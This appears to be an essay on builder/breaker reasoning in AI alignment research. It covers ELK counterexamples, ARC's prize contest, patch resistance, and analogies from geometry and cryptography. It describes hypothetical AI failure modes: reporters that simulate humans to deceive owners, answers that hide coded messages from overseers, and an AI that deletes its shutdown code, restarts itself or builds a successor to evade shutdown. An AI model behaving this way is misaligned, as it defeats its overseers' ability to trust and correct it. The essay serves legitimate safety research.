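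Christiano found that step 1 is contradictory, because a computer can't simulate a world containing itself down to the atoms. But step 4 doesn't depend on atoms. It requires only a model whose terms differ so much from human ones that translating them takes more effort than it is worth, so a revised version of the story survived. Later that year, he and his colleagues gave a version without atoms, in which the best model of the world might contain none of the variables that people know, such as the one for the diamond.

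Adding detail is therefore a good test of a particular story, but how much a contradiction helps the builder depends on which step it is in. To eliminate the whole class of stories, the builder would have to refute step 4, for example by showing that human concepts improve predictions enough to offset their own length.

Detail can also make a sound story seem worse than it is. Christiano expected stories to feel stranger as they became more concrete, and he included this one partly to show how much strangeness he would tolerate.

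### When a patch moves the failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, argued that if programmers respond to a surviving failure story by forbidding the behaviour it describes, the failure will often return in a slightly different form. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it gets smarter, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalize every drug on the list of prohibited substances. It then considers inventing a new drug, building a separate machine to administer heroin, paying humans to administer it, and advertising it. The programmers block each of these, and the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish. Later, when it has become too capable for anyone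 to edit against its will, it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

The patches work badly because each ban only moves the AI to its next-highest-scoring option. Suppose it gives heroin 100 points, cocaine 99, the advertising campaign 98 and jokes 10. If the programmers forbid heroin, the AI moves to cocaine. It won't return to jokes until they have forbidden everything harmful that scores above 10. If there are *b* such options, banning them one at a time takes *b* bans. The programmers could finish if the options stayed fixed, but a smarter AI thinks of new ones, so *b* can grow as fast as the programmers work. The exchange then resembles the one in which the breaker always answers with *n* + 1.

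Yudkowsky expected this under three conditions: the AI searches for whatever achieves its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the nearby options, and the designers have not specified exactly what they want. The second condition fails in noughts and crosses, where a designer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight is the centre under another description. The third fails in chess. The game is too complicated for a human to list the good moves, but winning is exactly defined, so designers don't need an endless series of patches to tell a program which positions are good.

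A commenter named Paul, evidently Christiano, found the argument basically sensible but read it as a reason to abandon that kind of design. He thought reasonable people would not try to build an AI that maximizes an explicit goal with a list of exceptions, since it looked "totally doomed". If he is right, that one change of design removes every story in the heroin series. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives Christiano had in mind, in which an AI takes actions its overseers would approve of, would also turn out to search for a maximum once somebody worked out the details, which would bring the same problem back.

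The companion article, Arbital's *Patch resistance*, defines a difficulty as patch-resistant if most simple solutions regenerate it somewhere else. One example is an AI with a shutdown button. The AI can achieve its goals better if it keeps running, so it deletes the shutdown code. When the designers penalize that, it writes a program that restarts it after the shutdown. When they penalize running after a shutdown, it builds another system to carry on its work while it is technically off.

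These stories all arise because the AI has something to gain from staying in operation, and each patch blocks one way of getting it. A constraint removes a whole class of stories when it rules out something that every story in the class depends on, as cutting off information about the date did for the reporter that lies after some year *N*. Here that would take a design in which the AI gained nothing by avoiding shutdown. But such a design would replace the original rather than add a constraint to it, so it would need its own search for failure stories. For instance, an AI that doesn't care about being switched off might not try to prevent someone from doing it by accident.

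Yudkowsky also attributes patch resistance to the complexity of what people value. If a good outcome depends on many independent features, correcting one doesn't correct the others. There is then no single mistake to find, and a builder who keeps adding exceptions may only make the definition longer. Arbital therefore recommends listing the strategies an AI may use instead of those it may not. This constraint is much stronger because it excludes dangerous options that nobody has thought of. It also excludes useful ones, and somebody still has to check that the permitted strategies are safe in the situations where the AI will use them.

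A patch-resistant problem can still have a solution, and Arbital describes a case from the history of AI in which one was found. Researchers once tried to write logical rules about burglar alarms.

- If the alarm rings, there is a burglar.
- If there is an earthquake, the alarm rings.
- If the alarm rings and there is an earthquake, there is no burglar.

Taken literally, these rules contradict each other whenever the ground shakes, since the first two imply a burglar and the third implies there was none. Researchers devised increasingly intricate logics that allowed exceptions, and special cases multiplied. A causal model needs no exceptions because it treats burglars and earthquakes as two possible causes of the alarm. Suppose that on a given night a burglar has a 1% chance and an earthquake a 0.1% chance, independently, and that the alarm rings exactly when at least one occurs. The alarm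 then rings with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.01099. When it does, the probability of a burglar is 0.01/0.01099, or about 91%. If the owner then learns that there was an earthquake, that fully explains the alarm, and the probability of a burglar drops back to 1%.

A commenter on the article saw the same pattern in theoretical research generally, saying that every promising approach has at least one thing that doesn't quite work and that researchers can't get past the obstacle until they understand it. So a run of failed patches is good evidence that the builder has missed the cause, but rather weak evidence that no repair exists.

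It can be hard to tell which kind of constraint one has. Some entrants in the ELK contest proposed exposing the human simulator by adding tasks about predicting humans to the training objective. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* answered these proposals with an *obfuscated* human simulator, whose workings are so scrambled that it does badly on the extra tasks and doesn't help anyone predict humans. The proposals targeted a sign of the human simulator that a reporter can avoid showing while still simulating a human.

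### Ruling stories out by assumption

Builders can also rule out some failure stories without changing the proposal, by assuming something about the world, as Christiano does when every algorithm looks doomed. For example, he has assumed "strategy-stealing", roughly the idea that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategies an unaligned AI would use to gain influence.

An anonymous entrant in the ELK contest thought some such step was unavoidable. The entrant reduced the vault to three yes-or-no values: whether the diamond is a fake, whether something that looks like a diamond is visible, and the AI's answer. Humans can't see the first value. The AI could be honest, report only what is visible, or be honest except on rare random occasions, and the builder knows nothing about its inner workings. The entrant concluded that somebody has to say what kind of AI they are defending against,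 because otherwise "we can always handwave away any 'solution'".

A reader objected that the simplification removed what makes the problem solvable. In the original problem, some action sequences are simple enough for humans to follow, and a method might extend what it learns from those to the complicated ones. The entrant's model has only three yes-or-no values, so there is nothing to extend. The criticism of the model is fair, but the reader's hope also depends on an assumption about how the AI extends what it has learned.

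A later theorem makes the point more exactly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent the world as a network of causes, some of which the developers can't observe. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable. During training, an evaluator rewards whatever answers the evaluator believes. Suppose that

- the evaluator makes no mistakes in training,
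- the evaluator would make mistakes in some other circumstances, and
- the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training.

The strategy may produce a simulator of the evaluator rather than an honest agent. For example, an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels may learn to predict the engineer, even if every label is right. It will then approve code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, the result is worse, because every agent that performs optimally is then a simulator.

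The theorem covers only indifferent strategies. For these, collecting more correct labels won't help as long as the evaluator could go wrong somewhere outside the training data. A strategy that favours some internal structures over others isn't indifferent, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a network. They also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the story that defeated imitative generalization. The simulator is still possible under that assumption, so removing one class of stories can leave another intact.

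If an assumption is false, the failure stories it ruled out come back. The contest entrant said that nobody can elicit knowledge from an arbitrary AI, but that it might be possible with an AI built with a particular technique and running on particular hardware. The entrant also said it isn't safe to assume that nobody will ever build an AI whose algorithms we don't understand or whose hardware we don't control.

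Demski therefore wants a safety argument to state its assumptions, and to make them as few and as plausible as possible. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* he also proposes counting how many assumptions can fail before the argument does, which he calls a safety margin. Suppose there are three assumptions, each with an independent 90% chance of being true. An argument that needs all three holds with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. If the builder instead has three arguments, each needing a different pair of assumptions, one argument still holds when any single assumption fails. The probability that at least one holds is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or about 97%.

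Real assumptions about neural networks would probably not be independent, so the gain would be smaller. Demski also warned that people can inflate the margin by counting arguments that don't meet their own standards. He pointed out that a single sound argument has a margin of zero, even though having one would be very welcome.

### When the objections become technical

Demski thought the players could judge their progress by the kind of objection the breaker raises. In the early game, plans and objections are both informal. If the breaker thinks a plan is doomed, they should produce a counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. A breaker who instead raises a fiddly technical point presumably finds the plan plausible on its own terms and needs more detail to judge it. The players have then moved towards the late game, where plans and objections are very formal.

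This fits the two quantities in the lock example. A breaker who has run out of stories that defeat the whole category has to wait for the builder to choose a version. But technical objections are an imperfect sign of progress. Demski admitted that a breaker may vaguely feel that the whole plan is doomed but be able to describe only small technical flaws. If the feeling is right, the breaker will reject one version after another on technical grounds, and the builder will never reach a safe one. Demski considered that progress too, though slow.

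Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, complained in a comment that designing around speculative dangers pushes builders toward a small set of contorted designs. He argued that if researchers had to commit to a scheme tomorrow, they should add up their current probabilities for its failures. But if they can still run experiments, much of their uncertainty is temporary, and they may abandon a good, simple method because of a danger that experiments would have ruled out.

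If a builder accepts four such dangers in turn, the resulting scheme contains four sets of precautions. If each danger has an independent 50% chance of being real, the chance that all four sets were needed is one in sixteen. Someone who wants safety in the worst case might not mind, since the scheme would still work if the dangers were imaginary. But each precaution adds a component that can bring new failure stories, which makes Turner's complaint more serious than one about wasted effort.

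Demski answered that the game resembles a search through a tree of possibilities. A counterexample lowers the builder's estimate of one branch, and the builder should return to it if the others turn out worse. Players may forget to do this because they give counterexamples too much weight, but he did not blame the game for this. If the breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder can test it next. Turner largely accepted this and said that he had been criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it.

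They still disagreed about what the tests would show. Demski doubted that observations of today's networks would apply to far more capable ones. He suspected that a large enough network would contain, by chance, a part that models its own training process, and that training would have to steer away from that part. Turner replied that simple features form early and shape what the network learns afterwards. He also thought Demski's argument proved too much, since one could make it against any training objective.

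Demski said he would regard the problem of AIs that deceive their trainers as basically solved if somebody found a measure of simplicity and good reason to believe that it filters out networks that model their own training. The measure would also have to be compatible with everything else people want from an AI. An argument for such a constraint would remove a whole class of failure stories at once. He doubted that the length of the shortest program would work as the measure, because the simplest program that fits a lot of data from our universe may well model the universe, including the training process. As far as he knew, people had tried to make such an argument and nobody had succeeded.

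## The record of the search for a way to elicit latent knowledge

Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) have tried one such constraint after another. For each strategy in the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues explained how it dealt with the previous counterexample and then described the next one. Other people submitted nearly two hundred more proposals, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its reasons for thinking they would fail.

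### Better labels for the reporter

The first three strategies improve the training data. In the baseline strategy, humans label videos of clumsy thefts, and a reporter that simulates a human viewer gets every label right. So the builder asks a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then label the result herself.

Suppose people could find a hundred vulnerabilities in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits 9. A viewer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, sees no sign of them and concludes that nobody tampered with anything. A reporter that simulates this viewer now gets the label wrong, so the repair works against it. But the breaker can update the old counterexample by imagining a reporter that simulates a much more thorough viewer, who checks for all hundred. This reporter misses only the attacks that rely on something no human knows,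 like the one involving transistors.

The builder next uses AI assistants to extend what humans know, so that the operator can stage attacks no unaided person would understand. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that people could train such assistants safely. The bad reporter again simulates a human, this time the best-informed one the assistants can produce, but the failure story now needs the premise that gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with much less compute than anything resembling science would take. For example, a stronger version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less compute to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. A builder who has to stay competitive can't spend the compute to get every explanation, so the vault's AI will know things that the operator is never taught.

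Imitative generalization was meant to close that gap by searching directly for a better model that humans can use. The counterexample, in which the best model has no variable for the diamond, does have a new cause. Christiano and colleagues thought that people who could examine such a model might recognize the correct translation. But they wanted a procedure for checking translations that would work for any model, and they didn't have one.

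The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues helps explain why better labels were not enough. Changing who labels the data, or how much the labeller knows, doesn't make a strategy favour honest agents over simulators. They also proved that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers is therefore a reasonable way to encourage honesty during training, and the danger is what the agent does after training.

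The impossibility theorem is a single argument against a whole class of proposals, and with it the builder could have skipped several rounds. But it shows only that these strategies can't guarantee honesty, so a builder who cared about probabilities might still find some of them useful.

### Penalties for the wrong kind of reporter

The ELK report had reached a similar conclusion informally, so its next five strategies depend on the reporter's internals. Each adds a penalty meant to be larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator, which would break the tie between them.

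The simplest proposal is to penalize complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of a human, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary. Let *h* be the length of the simulator and *t*(*n*) the length of the translator for a predictor with *n* variables. The penalty favours the translator only if

*t*(*n*) < *h*.

The human's model doesn't grow with the predictor, so *h* stays the same. But *t*(*n*) may keep growing. For example, the question might be how many people are in the room, while the predictor represents the room as molecules, then atoms, then fields as it grows. This counterexample is new because answering honestly becomes harder as the predictor grows.

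The builder then penalizes computation time, because the simulator has to reason through the human's model while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. The breaker responds with mostly a variant of the previous counterexample. If the reasoning problems in the training data are fairly easy, simulating the human takes a fixed amount of computation, and translation again takes more once the predictor is large enough. Christiano and colleagues thought the builder had much more hope of overcoming this counterexample than the earlier ones. They couldn't rule out a clever dataset whose problems were hard enough to favour the translator.

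The builder also tries penalizing reporters for how much of the predictor's calculation they need. The predictor works out the video last, so an honest reporter can stop reading once the predictor has settled where the diamond is. The breaker responds with a new kind of story, in which a robber first rigs the camera so well that no human will ever notice, and only then decides whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, humans are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be is still undecided. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point needs less of the calculation than an honest one, so the penalty favors it.

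The builder's fourth penalty applies to reporters that work with many predictors. The translator would give gibberish if attached to a different predictor, just as a dictionary works for only one language, but the simulator needs only the video and would work with many. The breaker replies with another new trick, a simulator that first checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor and gives nonsense answers if it isn't. For the check to be simple, the predictor must have a short description, whereas the earlier counterexamples needed the predictor to be enormous. A model of physics can be enormous and still have a short description, since a vast number of atoms can obey a few simple laws.

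Finally, the builder compares the reporter's answers across many situations. If two thefts are nearly identical and the reporter mentions only the one a human could spot, something is wrong. The breaker proposes a reporter that works out how to look consistent under any check a human can apply. Christiano and colleagues supported this with the same argument they had used about computation time, and admitted that the argument was "very far from watertight".

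About half of the eight counterexamples reuse an earlier one with a better simulator or an extra premise. All eight end with a reporter that outputs what a human would believe, but failure stories belong to one class only if a single argument can rule them all out, and nobody has found such an argument for these eight. For example, a length penalty that eliminates the simulator when the predictor is small has no effect when the predictor is large.

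The breaker's job also became harder. By the end, a counterexample needed a predictor that was huge but simple to describe, training problems easy enough to simulate with little computation, and consistency that was easy to fake. Christiano and colleagues had first thought that the core of the problem was finding *any* training objective that prefers the translator. After these rounds, they no longer knew whether there was a fundamental difficulty. They also expected another kind of counterexample, in which the predictor itself learns to pursue goals, and couldn't say whether mismatched concepts made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Christiano gave a 25% chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture.

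### The contest

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 each, along with 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had already listed. About one in six did, though the judges acknowledged that many decisions were fuzzy and that their standards differed somewhat between the two halves of the contest.

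ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families according to what it thought would defeat them.

| What the proposals would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The reporter picks at random among answers that fit the video |
| Penalize reporters that help to predict humans | The reporter scrambles its model of the human |
| Reward answers that help another AI | The reporter puts coded messages in its answers |
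| Penalize abrupt changes in the answers | The predictor's own description of the world changes abruptly |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter reads | It takes less reading to tell what humans will believe |
| Compress the predictor's state first | The shortest summary keeps only what humans would believe |
| Change an answer, rerun the predictor and check the results | The reporter treats the change as a coded instruction |
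| Train reporters for a series of stronger predictors | The predictor adopts a new way of thinking, and simulation is the cheapest way to cover it |
| Let the predictor hand work to a model of human reasoning | The predictor invents scenarios that make this model do useful sums |
| Train on better and better evaluators, then extrapolate | The reporter simulates a better evaluator who still misses some thefts |
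| Train in simulations where the truth is known | Honesty does not carry over to the real world |
| Hide parts of the input | The reporter simulates a human and allows for the missing parts |
| Reward answers that help a human to predict the video | A simulator's answers help the human more |
| Train several reporters and favour agreement | The simulators agree with each other |
| Give the human raters AI assistants | The reporter simulates a human with assistants |
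| Add sensors or make them harder to tamper with | The vault's AI tampers with them anyway |

The proposals about helping another AI show how the judges distinguished a familiar counterexample from a new one. The hope was that true answers would be especially useful to the other AI, but it can learn more from a dishonest reporter. Suppose humans are unsure about 20 independent yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time. Honest answers then carry about 0.47 bits of information each on average, or 9.4 bits in total. A reporter that ignores the truth and uses its answers as a code can send 20 bits.

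Some entrants blocked this by removing variations in wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. ARC then had to imagine a reporter that hides its messages in its answers about facts that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Builders could exclude questions about the moon, but when someone may have tampered with a camera, there are always facts the video doesn't settle. ARC considered such a reporter a substantive extra assumption, so it gave prizes to the proposals it could defeat only by making that assumption, and honourable mentions to those the simpler code defeated.

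The series of stronger predictors came from an idea ARC considered common among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest while it is still simple will stay honest because each update is small. The objection is that a predictor may develop a second way of thinking alongside the first, relying on it only very slightly at the beginning. Even then, an honest reporter needs a whole new dictionary to translate the second way of thinking. If simulating a human is easier than learning that dictionary, training may add a human simulator for the second way of thinking and leave the reporter honest about the first.

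One entrant thought ARC had no counterexample to his fifth proposal. It would train a model to work backwards from a question *Q* and an answer *A* to the predictor's internal state *z*, and then choose the answer that maximizes

P(*A* | *Q*) × P(*z* | *Q*, *A*).

A judge had classified this as helping another AI. The entrant objected that coded messages would only make the model worse at predicting *z*. The judge agreed that he had misremembered the proposal, restated it and offered a different counterexample. In this one, the model generates a picture of the world from the human's point of view and fills in the rest of *z* at random. The entrant replied that random filling would score terribly and wrote a more precise version. The judge answered that the details left open could lead to totally different behaviour. The proposal therefore had no known failure story for a short time, mainly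 because the breakers had misread it.

### Few stories or few breakers

ARC was surprised by how much the proposals converged, and wrote that most of them explored approaches it had also considered. If 197 entries can be sorted into sixteen families, perhaps there are only a few classes of failure stories, and a builder who dealt with those would be nearly finished. At least five of the counterexamples also explicitly assume that simulating a human is much simpler or faster than translating honestly, and an argument that this can't happen would weaken all five.

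But ARC's surprise was about the builders' proposals, and their similarity doesn't show that few things can go wrong with them. ARC had given all the entrants the same vault, the same two reporters and a report full of worked examples. One proposal, limiting what the reporter reads, extends a strategy from that report, and ARC answered it with a counterexample of identical structure. Many entrants presumably also came from the same small field. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest existed mostly to find people for ARC to hire, and ARC then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. Applicants therefore had good reason to show that they could play the game the way ARC did.

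The judges were also the breakers, who need only one counterexample to reject a proposal. Suppose ARC knew five counterexamples and each had an independent 50% chance of defeating any given entry. At least one of the five would defeat 1 − 0.5⁵ of the entries, or about 97%. ARC would then have little reason to look for a sixth, so it would sort nearly all entries under those five, however many other counterexamples existed. Estimating how many counterexamples remain undiscovered from how often searchers find the same ones requires searchers who work more independently than this.

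The second reading seems safer to me, at least for the number of stories. The contest is some evidence that builders in this field tend to think of the same repairs. But ARC reported that several submissions contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before, so both lists were still growing.

No one ran out of failure stories on either reading, because ARC accepted no proposal as a solution. In a comment on the results, Xu wrote that ARC had spent about nine months on the problem. He thought they had mostly ruled out a simple trick, but they hadn't found a core obstruction. He gave perhaps a one-in-three chance that the whole problem could be solved in the worst case. Some readers wanted ARC to relax the problem by assuming something about the AI's structure, but Xu didn't expect to do so before finding a fundamental reason the original problem was impossible.

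### What became of the search

By November 2022 ARC was working on a different kind of strategy. Christiano (2022), in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposed finding the usual reason the camera shows a diamond, which is that the diamond is there, and then checking whether that reason applies in each new case. If someone has tampered with the camera, the picture has a different explanation. But an honest defence against a new kind of theft might also have an unusual explanation, so the method would need a way to distinguish it from tampering.

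The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three parts: defining what an explanation is, finding sufficiently specific explanations of what a model does, and checking whether a particular case of the behaviour happened because of a given explanation. The researchers expected significant progress on the first and third within six months, but had no simple story about why the second should be tractable. This partly reversed the breaker's usual role of looking for a plausible story of failure, since the researchers now lacked a plausible story of success.

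ARC's 2024 overview of its work, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, still treated anomaly detection as its most promising route to ELK. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC recommended a series of posts criticising the plan by David Matolcsi, who had worked there. In 2025 an ARC researcher wrote on its blog that conceptual and theoretical progress was the fastest he had seen since 2022. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, the team had moved to theory about simple networks with random parameters. It was trying to estimate quantities from a network's structure at least as well as by sampling the network's behaviour.

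The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, online by June 2026, gives one researcher's account of where this led. ARC now hopes to follow a model's training, record each piece of structure as the model acquires it, use the record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Anomaly detection has become an optional part of this plan. The researcher wrote that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he couldn't begin to say how it would work. He said work on it had mostly been put off, although many of his colleagues remained optimistic.

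Two of the old counterexamples reappear in this plan. In the contest, ARC had imagined a simulator whose workings were too scrambled for anyone to recognize. In the 2026 account, the same possibility is a reason why analysing a finished network may be hopeless in the worst case, so the plan is to watch the training. The plan also has an answer to the transistor attack. If the model learns a scientific fact that no human knows, the record of its training is supposed to contain that fact too, so the estimate would take it into account. This is still a hope, and the researcher admitted that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in this way. He said that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". He thought the most neglected part of the agenda was the question of what to align the AI *to*.

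In these accounts, ARC never reports an ELK strategy for which it could think of no failure story. It also has not found the other outcome it hoped for, a test case that defeats every strategy and makes the problem look impossible. ARC had said it would keep working on similar theoretical problems until it became more pessimistic about solving them or grew enough to branch out, and neither condition requires a proposal to survive. As of June 2026, ARC described its research as the search for formal explanations of what neural networks do. No decisive counterexample to anomaly detection is on record, but a breaker can hardly produce one until someone specifies the method.

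Others have continued to propose strategies for ELK. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, published in August 2026, trains a language model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each evaluator is. At deployment, it asks the model for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. It cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that their activations contain information about what is true.

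This closely resembles a family of contest proposals. ARC had considered labelling each judgement with a number *n* for the quality of the evaluator, so that the model learns how judgements change with *n* and can extrapolate. ARC's objection was that the model may learn only what the training data look like for each *n*. Given an *n* that never occurred, it may predict the judgement that would appear if that label had got into the data, perhaps by accident. Evidence that models have latent knowledge doesn't rule out this failure story, which already assumes that the model has it. Experiments could show whether real models behave this way, but under the worst-case standard the 2022 counterexample still applies until somebody shows that it is implausible.

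## What happened in mathematics, cryptography and software

A few people spent a few years searching for an ELK strategy. Mathematicians, cryptographers and programmers have looked for counterexamples for much longer, and in some cases they no longer find any. The reasons the search ended differ by field, and some would be hard to reproduce in alignment.

### A formula about solids

Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that if a solid has flat faces, its corners minus its edges plus its faces (*V* − *E* + *F*) came to 2 in every case he tried. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described what followed in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), in which pupils in an imaginary classroom repeat the arguments of real mathematicians, mostly from the nineteenth century. Their teacher begins with a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy.

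1. Remove one face and stretch the rest of the surface flat, as if it were rubber. With one face gone, it remains to show that *V* − *E* + *F* = 1.
2. Cut every face into triangles by drawing diagonals. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Take away the outer triangles one at a time. Each removal costs either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same.
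4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The pupils soon find solids that break the formula.

| Solid | *V* | *E* | *F* | *V* − *E* + *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a smaller cube standing on its top face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

One pupil refuses to call the hollow cube a polyhedron. Lakatos named this move monster-barring, and its weakness is that the picture frame requires another change to the definition. Another pupil restricts the formula to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. This restriction is safe but excludes too much. An L-shaped block isn't convex, but it still satisfies the formula, with 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

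Lakatos preferred a third response, finding the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and making it a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube breaks step 1. It has an inner and an outer surface, and removing a face from one doesn't make it possible to flatten both. So the theorem should cover only solids whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is gone, which also excludes the picture frame. The cube with a smaller cube on top meets this condition but breaks step 2. Its top face is a ring around the smaller cube, and a line drawn across the ring adds an edge without cutting the face in two. This changes the total from 3 to 16 − 25 + 11 = 2. The theorem therefore also needs the condition that no face has a hole in it.

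Henri Poincaré put the question in exact terms in the 1890s. Suppose that no face has a hole, that the surface of the solid never touches itself, and that it consists of separate pieces, the *i*-th of which has *g*ᵢ tunnels through it. Then

*V* − *E* + *F* = Σ (2 − 2*g*ᵢ).

The hollow cube's surface has two pieces and no tunnels, which gives 4. The picture frame's surface has one piece and one tunnel, which gives 0. The old counterexamples are now ordinary cases of a more general theorem, and nobody expects a new counterexample.

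The counterexamples ran out roughly 150 years after Euler's observation, when a proof about exactly defined objects ended the search. Lakatos pointed out that a critic can still ask whether the exact definition captures what people meant by a polyhedron. This matters little in geometry, because anyone who prefers another definition can study that too. It would matter much more for a builder who proved that an AI met a technical definition of safety, because the AI could still hurt people.

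A builder has versions of all three responses. Calling a failure story implausible resembles monster-barring, and limiting an AI to simple tasks resembles the retreat to convex solids. The third response would turn each failure story into a stated condition on the training, which looks like the most useful habit for alignment researchers to borrow. But a condition helps only if somebody can check it. Although a pupil can see whether a face of a solid has a hole, nobody can yet tell from a trained network whether translating its concepts takes more computation than simulating a human.

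### How stories about secrets became a definition

Christiano said that researchers in the early days of modern cryptography told informal stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions such as *semantic security*.

One such story concerns a bidder who encrypts either "yes" or "no" with a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt but not to decrypt. If the method always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper can learn the message without breaking the key, by encrypting both words and seeing which result matches the bidder's. In other stories she learns only whether two messages are the same, or whether a number is even. A designer who repaired these leaks one at a time would not know how many were left.

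Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali dealt with all of them at once in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). Let *m* be the message, *c* its ciphertext and *f*(*m*) any fact about the message. A method is semantically secure if, for every efficient attacker *A* who sees *c*, there is an efficient guesser *G* who doesn't see it and does practically as well:

Pr[*A*(*c*) = *f*(*m*)] − Pr[*G* = *f*(*m*)] is negligible.

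This has to hold for every *f* and every way of choosing messages. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length. No method that always encrypts a message the same way can pass, so Goldwasser and Micali made encryption random. They proved their method secure, assuming that it is hard to tell squares from certain non-squares in arithmetic that wraps around at a product of two large primes.

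This argument for absence rules out an infinite class of stories, but it doesn't cover those in which the attacker can succeed without learning anything. In Goldwasser and Micali's method, anyone can flip the encrypted bit by multiplying the ciphertext by a publicly known number, so a rival could turn the bidder's "yes" into "no" without reading it. Cryptographers later wrote stronger definitions for attackers who alter messages or get some of them decrypted. According to Christiano, cryptographers still sometimes go back to informal stories when they need a new definition.

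The precedent supports his hope that alignment researchers can start from vague stories and end with something exact. Friedl and colleagues' definition of an honest answer is arguably a step in that direction. But cryptographers had an easier start, because they could list what an eavesdropper sees and knew which party was the attacker. In the SmartVault, the system that protects the diamond might also deceive the owner, and researchers also have to define what it means for that system to "know" something.

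### Attacks that the proofs did not cover

A security proof that assumes an attacker sees only ciphertexts does not cover one who can also measure how long decryption takes. Paul Kocher considered such an attacker in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996). A simple RSA program decrypts a message by going through the secret key bit by bit. It does one multiplication for every bit and a second one if the bit is 1. If each multiplication takes a microsecond, the key 1011 takes seven microseconds and the key 1000 takes five. Kocher showed that an attacker who times many such operations may be able to recover the whole key.

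The theorems about RSA stayed true, but they concerned what an attacker can compute from the ciphertext *c*, and this attacker also had the running time *t*. Programmers can answer the whole class of timing stories by making the running time independent of the key, or by scrambling the input first, as Kocher suggested. Three years later, he and two colleagues recovered keys from measurements of a device's power consumption, which called for different defences. The physical machine has many properties that the mathematical model omits, and no complete list of them exists. A proof about an idealized vault would have the same gap. The breaker in the ELK report found a similar one by imagining an attack that used an obscure fact about transistors.

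A proof can also be wrong. OCB2 is a way of using a *block cipher*, which scrambles short blocks of data, to keep a long message secret and detect tampering. It came with a security proof, and in 2009 it became part of an international standard. About fourteen years after its designers proposed it, Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker who sees one encrypted message, and already knows almost all of its contents, can forge another. They wrote that researchers had studied the scheme extensively and widely trusted it because of its proofs. Their attack broke only the protection against tampering, but in a longer paper with the same main title, Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) showed how to break secrecy as well.

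The error was in how two correct parts were combined. OCB2 relies on a component that is secure only if the surrounding scheme uses it under certain technical restrictions, and OCB2 doesn't always meet them. The designers introduced the flaw when they changed an earlier version to make it faster. The proof for OCB2's successor, OCB3, also has a gap, though a much smaller one. OCB3 needs a new number, called a nonce, for each message, and *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces allowing for a break* traces the gap to a condition that the proof used but didn't state. If the nonces are short, an attacker can defeat both secrecy and tamper detection until the user changes the key, even when the software follows the design correctly.

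For fourteen years OCB2 had what looked like a proof that it was secure, and reviewers may have searched less hard for attacks because of it. A safety argument for an AI would probably be longer and less formal than this proof, so it would have more places where one part relies on a condition that another part violates. That is a reason to keep looking for failure stories even after someone has argued that there are none. Proofs are still useful, because the attackers found OCB2's flaw by comparing the proof's conditions with what the scheme did.

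### Ten years of failing to break SIKE

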